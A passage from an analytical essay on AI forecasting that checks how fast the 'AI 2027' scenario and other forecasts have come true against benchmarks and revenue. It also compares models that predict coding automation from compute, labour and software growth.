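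The comparison is inexact because the October score came from a revised version of the test. The revision raised one model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%, so it doesn't seem to have made the test clearly easier or harder. Even so, an early pace multiplier has a small denominator, so one good product release can double the multiplier.

Readers of the July post made their own SWE-bench forecast by extrapolating from successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which had gained about 3.5 points a month. They projected a score of 83 or 84% by the end of August. That forecast also failed, since the best single-attempt score was still around 75%. Extrapolating from a short record is as unreliable when the trend is good as when it is bad.

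The October post also calculated a stretch. If progress was 25% slower than predicted, the events predicted for January 2027 would move to about June, and if it was 33% slower, to August. But the post expressed doubt that this was the right way to think about a slowdown. If AI has to reach some threshold before it can speed up research, a small delay in reaching it could have much larger effects later. Another commenter objected that poor predictive accuracy doesn't mean every predicted event will be delayed by the same factor.

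### A reason to expect every scenario to run late

Another objection in the same discussion would explain the shortfall without any slowdown. The writers built their scenario partly by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. Each step can take much longer than its most likely duration but can't take less than zero time, so adding up the most likely durations gives a total that is too short.

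Suppose a scenario has ten steps in a row, and each one most likely takes two months. Suppose also that each step's duration follows a lognormal distribution, in which durations can be much longer than expected but never negative, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the natural-log scale. Then each step takes 3.4 months on average, and the whole scenario takes about 34 months instead of 20. A forecaster who correctly judged the most likely duration of every step would still see events move at about 0.58 of the forecast pace.

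This supports the stretch. If every step has the same skew, each part of the scenario takes on average about 1.7 times its most likely duration, and multiplying the remaining durations by a constant is the right correction. The correction fails if later steps are more uncertain than earlier ones, as they surely are in a forecast of superintelligence. A step with a spread of 0.8 takes on average 2.6 times its most likely duration, so a multiplier measured on the early, predictable steps would be too small for the later ones.

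It is unclear how much of this applies to *AI 2027*. Lifland replied that the writers had mixed the two approaches, sometimes picking the most likely next event and sometimes adjusting so the whole path looked plausible. They also knew from the start that the scenario was on the fast side of their expectations.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo and colleagues, has pointed out another limit of the early grades. The early predictions mostly extrapolated benchmark scores, while the later ones depend on a more controversial theory of AI improving itself. He was warning against reading too much into early successes, but the warning applies equally to early shortfalls. The scenario has AI speeding up research by a factor of only 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 by the end of that year, so the February grading, which stopped at the end of 2025, tested almost none of the feedback that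 produces the rapid events of 2027. If that feedback is weaker than the writers think, those events would be delayed much more than a pace of 0.65 implies, and if it is stronger they would be delayed less.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

*AI 2027* is one scenario by a small group, but a larger set of forecasts for the same period is available for comparison. In a survey run by the AI Digest around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters followed the AI Digest or read its newsletter. Half of the forecasters expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the public.

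The last column below divides the actual gain by the median forecast of the gain. For a quantity that rises in a straight line, this ratio is the pace multiplier.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
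| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The median ratio is 1.1, so this group was about right on average, but the seven ratios vary even more than the scenario's grades. Of the five benchmarks, only SWE-bench fell clearly short, and it was one of the two the July post relied on. Someone who had chosen Cybench instead would have sped up the timeline.

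Epoch AI didn't think forecasters as a group should update much on the SWE-bench miss. Forecasters had good reasons to expect a high score, since AI companies were competing hard on the benchmark, reasoning models suited it, and scores on other tests had climbed quickly once they passed the middle of the range. Errors in the benchmark don't explain the result, because they affect perhaps 5 to 10% of the questions, and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point. The shortfall may have been chance.

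Of the 146 survey respondents who gave a usable 80% range for SWE-bench, 87% included the actual score, so the result is weak evidence that their picture of AI progress was wrong. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the outcome, so there is a better case for updating toward faster revenue growth. Part of that miss again came from the starting point. The survey gave a figure that included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even from $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have produced only about $19 billion.

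Individual forecasters may still learn something from a missed prediction. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 had predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. People with later dates were slightly more accurate on the benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups often disagree about what benchmark scores mean for the real world, and neither a year of scores nor a time stretch calculated from them can settle that.

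The FrontierMath forecasts also show how people overreact to single results. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before that result and about 10% too high after it.

### Forecasters who changed their minds twice

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, her 2026 forecast for year-end time horizons already looked too conservative. Slowing that forecast to correct for the 2025 benchmark misses would have made it less accurate.

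FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks when each forecaster expected AI to surpass the best human coders. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that had contributed its own estimates to the timelines work for *AI 2027*. During 2025, three of the scenario's writers moved their dates later, towards the company's more conservative view. In the first quarter of 2026, two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The February grade of 65% came out during this reversal. The group later cited it as a reason to expect the milestone sooner, because the *AI 2027* scenario at two thirds speed still reaches coding automation earlier than their medians did.

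### Situational Awareness after two years

*Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, can be graded over a longer period. It argued that effective compute would keep growing about tenfold a year, with computing power and better algorithms each contributing a factor of about three, and that this made artificial general intelligence by 2027 strikingly plausible.

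Nathan Delisle checked the numbers a year later and found that they roughly supported the growth rate, with individual models up to about threefold above or below the trend line. On a trend of tenfold a year, threefold is half a year's progress, so a model released one year after the essay could show a pace of 0.5 to 1.5 times the forecast even if the trend were exactly right. *AI 2027* was about 16 months old when its writers graded it in August 2026, and the February grade covered only its first nine months.

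A scorecard at the two-year mark covered eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*. Three were on track, including investment in data centres, which had run ahead of Aschenbrenner's projections. One was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. Revenue was behind: the essay had sketched a yearly rate of about $100 billion, and in March 2026 the most generous estimate for the industry was about $60 billion. The same revenue growth was ahead of *AI 2027* and behind *Situational Awareness* because the pace multiplier depends on the forecast as much as on the technology.

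The essay's wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade as the leading companies kept their algorithms secret. Instead, Chinese developers released open models that trailed the best proprietary ones by three to six months, at a fraction of the price. A narrower version of the claim is defensible, since the very best models have stayed proprietary. But the gap was supposed to widen, and it stayed at a few months. The original prediction isn't merely late, so no pace multiplier gives a date on which it comes true.

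## Models that track the inputs to AI progress

A time stretch is applied to results such as benchmark scores, revenue and milestones passed. Some forecasters instead model the inputs that produce them: the computing power AI companies buy, the researchers they employ, the experiments those researchers run, and the help AI itself gives. These models can slow each input separately, much as Wright's law can account for a slowdown in production because it predicts costs from cumulative production instead of the date.

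Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and its software efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and a milestone that needs three more orders of magnitude is 2.8 years away. If, after the first year, compute growth drops to twofold a year, effective compute grows by only 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and the milestone arrives after 3.5 years. A time stretch based on the pace multiplier at the end of the first year, which was 1.0, would have left the date unchanged.

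Waiting another year only partly fixes this. By the end of year two, the company has reached the level forecast for year 1.72, so its average pace is 0.86 of the forecast speed. Stretching the whole forecast to match that average puts the milestone at 3.2 years. To get 3.5, the forecaster has to calculate the pace for the second year alone, which is 0.72 of the forecast speed, and apply it to the remaining progress.

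A slowdown in one input can also spread to another, or something else can offset it. All four cases in this table have the same first year.

| After the first year | Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4x | 3x | 2.8 years |
| Only compute slows | 2x | 3x | 3.5 years |
| Software slows in proportion, for lack of experiments | 2x | 1.7x | 4.6 years |
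| AI doubles the speed of software progress | 2x | 9x | 2.5 years |

Forecasters mostly agree that compute growth will slow at some point. They disagree about which of the last three rows will follow.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* is the most detailed attempt to answer that question. The group released it in December 2025 to replace the models behind *AI 2027*. The model assumes in advance how the leading company's computing power and human workforce will change over time. It gives fixed shares of the computing power to training new systems, running experiments and running AI coders.

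Effective compute represents capability. As it rises, the share of coding tasks AI can do grows along a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The curve's default ceiling is 105% because the group thinks AI will eventually do every coding task, and a curve with a ceiling of 100% would never reach 100%.

People then spend their time on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI did half the tasks at no cost, people would have twice as long for each of the others. Coding output would double if extra work on one task couldn't make up for too little on another. The model allows a little of this substitution, so output rises 2.8-fold instead. With 90% of tasks automated, it rises about 32-fold instead of 10-fold. But many coders working in parallel get less done than one coder working much faster, so the model takes roughly the square root, which reduces 32 to 5.6.

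Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company runs. Each is worth less without the other, and a tenfold increase in experiment compute counts as only about a 4.5-fold increase. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, to get research effort. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI gradually replaces the human researchers whose taste it exceeds.

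Research effort improves the software:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

Here S is software efficiency and β (beta) measures how much harder improvements get as software advances. Dividing both sides by S shows that the percentage growth rate is research effort divided by S^β. If effort is constant, growth keeps slowing, but if effort grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at that rate divided by β. A slowdown in compute therefore slows AI progress first through smaller training runs and then through fewer experiments.

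Better software raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves AI's research taste. Both increase research effort, which improves software further. Suppose research taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. If physical compute is fixed and only taste improves, research effort is proportional to S^m, and the equation becomes dS/dt ∝ S^(1+m−β). If m is larger than β, this is the hyperbola from the discussion of growth regimes, with an exponent e of m − β. A time stretch can correct an error in the speed of that curve but not an error in m − β. Lifland's parameters gave a 38% chance that m exceeds β.

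### Putting a compute slowdown into the stretch

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project used the model to adjust its stretched timeline for the slower growth in compute and staff that it expected. The 2025 data did not reflect this slowdown because compute had mostly kept pace with the scenario. The group first set the model's parameters to reproduce the stretched dates with no slowdown in inputs. Adding the slowdown then moved full coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028 and superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

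The start slipped by about six months and the end by about a year, so the transition lengthened from roughly 18 months to two years. A fixed delay would have moved both ends equally. Stretching the original scenario to a pace of 0.54 nearly reproduces the corrected dates, but the group had measured a pace of 0.65, which gave no basis for choosing 0.54.

The correction is also incomplete. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and including it would bring the dates forward. The group also cautions that slower growth in effective compute may not feel like slower progress. The August 2026 calculation, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, did not adjust for slower inputs. It needed a smaller adjustment, because a nearer date leaves less time for a slowdown to have an effect.

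### Three anchors and a stretch

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute that milestone requires. Until August 2026 this estimate came from time horizons, which are a weak basis for it. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone, and Thomas Kwa writes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that a single parameter, how superexponential the horizon's growth is, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

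The August update by Lifland and colleagues added two other anchors, one of which uses revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, so the group extends that relationship to the revenue it would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. The method leaves out profit margins and the share of chips serving customers, and the relationship may not stay exponential.

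The group's favourite anchor is coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1, and the simplest version assumes that this contribution doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives quite different dates:

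| Estimate changed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Contribution doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months, but the group lengthened it to 3.5 because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. The 1.04 is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study. The definition of the milestone matters least here, which is an advantage over time horizons.

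Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave basically the same answer in the full model. The stretched *AI 2027* timeline seemed to agree as well, giving mid-2027 at a 75% pace and early 2028 at 60%. The agreement is fairly loose, since the simple uplift calculation gives a date almost a year later than the 75% stretch, and the two match only at a pace of about 56%.

The agreement is weaker evidence if the methods' errors are correlated. If four methods each typically missed by 12 months and their errors were independent, their average would typically miss by about six months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the average would miss by nearly 11 months, only slightly better than one method alone.

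These methods overlap heavily. The anchors differ only in how they set the capability level for the Automated Coder. The same model then calculates when effective compute reaches that level, using the same paths for compute and staff. Kokotajlo supplied the parameter guesses for all of them. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing uplift parameters. Anthropic's surveys and sales are prominent in two of the anchors. The stretch isn't an independent check either, because the scenario's grades include uplift, revenue and time horizons, and Kokotajlo helped write both the scenario and the grades. Agreement among the four methods makes it less likely that an arithmetic mistake or one unusual measure is driving the date, but it wouldn't reveal an error in something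 they share.

Evidence of such an error may have emerged within three months. In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in the company's pace of progress. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up overall progress about 1.7-fold. Their August forecasts had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets.

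### Medians that moved out and back

The group's dates have swung by years while the inputs kept growing much as expected. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, and Lifland had added time for undiscovered mistakes. Critics found errors that summer. After fixes and other improvements, the date from the time-horizon version of the model, using Lifland's parameters, moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

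The December 2025 model then put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had. Much of this shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were both later than the date given by simply stretching the scenario to run at 65% of its original pace.

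Kokotajlo and colleagues moved the two medians earlier again in April 2026, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. With a constant doubling time, that change alone removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of the year and a half by which his median moved.

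The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, trusted the model less than the others did and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. By 10 November, after METR's assessment, everyone in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given the milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

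Most of these changes concern how much capability a given amount of compute produces and how much capability it takes to speed up research. An input model lets a forecaster state the uncertainty about these relationships, but doesn't remove it. The new dates also depend on a small part of the model. One of the methods behind them keeps only the simulated runs that match METR's estimate of the present acceleration, and in those runs the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 makes the forecast later, because it implies a more gradual rise.

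### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons at all. It treats coding and research taste as one skill, and its equation for software is

dS/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If f is 0.9, people concentrate on the remaining tenth, which has the same effect as having ten times the staff. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and compute contribute. Kwa made f rise along a logistic curve that never reaches 100%, and left out superexponential horizons.

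Growth in the outside inputs slows on a preset schedule. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its yearly growth falls from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

A hand calculation reproduces most of the result. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and effective compute 13-fold. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges for f and for how quickly capability turns into automation, AI needs about 6.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute to do 99% of the work. At that growth rate, this takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. The simulations give a median of 2032 because software efficiency grows somewhat more slowly than an exponential as improvements get harder, and compute growth slows too. When Kwa varied each parameter in turn, only β and the speed of automation moved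 the date much.

METR presents these as rough estimates from about 15 hours of work. The bigger weakness, which applies to every model of this kind, is that it is hard to test against past data. Hindcasts of technology costs could test a rule thousands of times on held-out data. Kwa considers a similar test infeasible here because AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is almost no data from that period for checking the model's main effect.

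### If compute growth slows

What would a compute slowdown alone do to time horizons? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments need compute above all and that extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Software growth then settles at a fixed multiple of compute growth. Since both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the argument concludes that

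growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with c constant. Halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon. This is the "software slows in proportion" row of the example above.

The team then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps roughly its old growth rate until about 2028 and then slows. On the old trend, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period, so no single multiplier covers them all.

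Their evidence for a constant c is modest. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are two families of open models, and the models within each family share algorithms but differ in size. In both families, horizons rose with training compute along nearly the same straight line on logarithmic scales, though the line flattened a little at the top. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the flattening partly to how developers trained the larger models, and they don't call the result decisive.

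Later data make the projected delays less certain. The horizon has doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, so either the growth rate of compute also doubled or c has changed. The doubling rate determines which milestones are reached before the slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take another 3.8 doublings. At one doubling every 100 days, that would happen in early 2027, so a slowdown in 2028 would not delay it.

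### Erdil's case for bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, who has worked at Epoch AI and is now at Google DeepMind, expects the inputs to hold progress back for much longer. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

Erdil estimates that remote work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. But revenue growth this fast usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil therefore expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling took a year, seven doublings would then take 26 years instead of seven.

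A sudden speed-up in AI research could overturn this forecast. Erdil doubts that better software alone could produce one on a roughly fixed stock of chips, a scenario known as a software-only singularity. Erdil argues that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and that real-world data would run short. Many important software advances also work only at large scale and take large amounts of compute to discover, so software progress would slow if growth in compute slowed. In 2025 Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong", and gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for a few months in the next decade while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

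Even the models with early dates contain a version of this bottleneck. Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. If the two exponents add up to 1, ten times the labour speeds up research by only 1.3 to 2.2 times. At 35%, a tenfold speed-up would need about 720 times the labour, which means automating more than 99.8% of the work. The AI Futures Model's estimate of how far unlimited coding labour could speed up research is just as uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times. Erdil is right if the true figure is near 2, but almost nothing would stop the feedback if it is near 201.

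We can check that range against the recent acceleration. Speeding up research 1.7-fold through labour alone takes about 4.6 times the labour if labour's weight is 35%, and 83 times if it is 12%. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of about 4 in April 2026, so the higher weight is far easier to reconcile with METR's estimate. The staff may well have overestimated the uplift, but they probably didn't underestimate it 20-fold. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is good evidence against a bottleneck that already limits progress, but weaker evidence about one that would appear only at a fivefold or tenfold speed-up.

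Erdil's point about messy work has held up better. Naam found that the same models' benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal research. If that ratio stays constant, it amounts to about five doublings, or a fixed delay of about 20 months at four months per doubling. If the ratio keeps growing, so does the delay. The *AI Futures Model* has no separate input for data, and Lifland suspects that adding one would make its forecast dates somewhat later.

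On a November 2026 podcast with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a software-only singularity a 10 to 20% chance within three years and put his median for full automation at 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). That median seems to be about five years earlier than his 2025 one, though the two milestones may not be identical. Kokotajlo put the chance of such a singularity above 50%.

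Erdil does expect runaway growth eventually, but through the whole economy, as AI does more of the world's work, the extra output pays for more chips, and more chips improve AI. *GATE* (2025), a model associated with Epoch AI, includes this loop. It links investment to effective compute, effective compute to the tasks AI can do, and those tasks to the output that funds the next round of investment. Neither the *AI Futures Model* nor Kwa's model includes the loop. In both, the forecaster chooses the path of compute in advance, so a collapse or boom in AI investment would change the predicted dates only if the forecaster revised that path.
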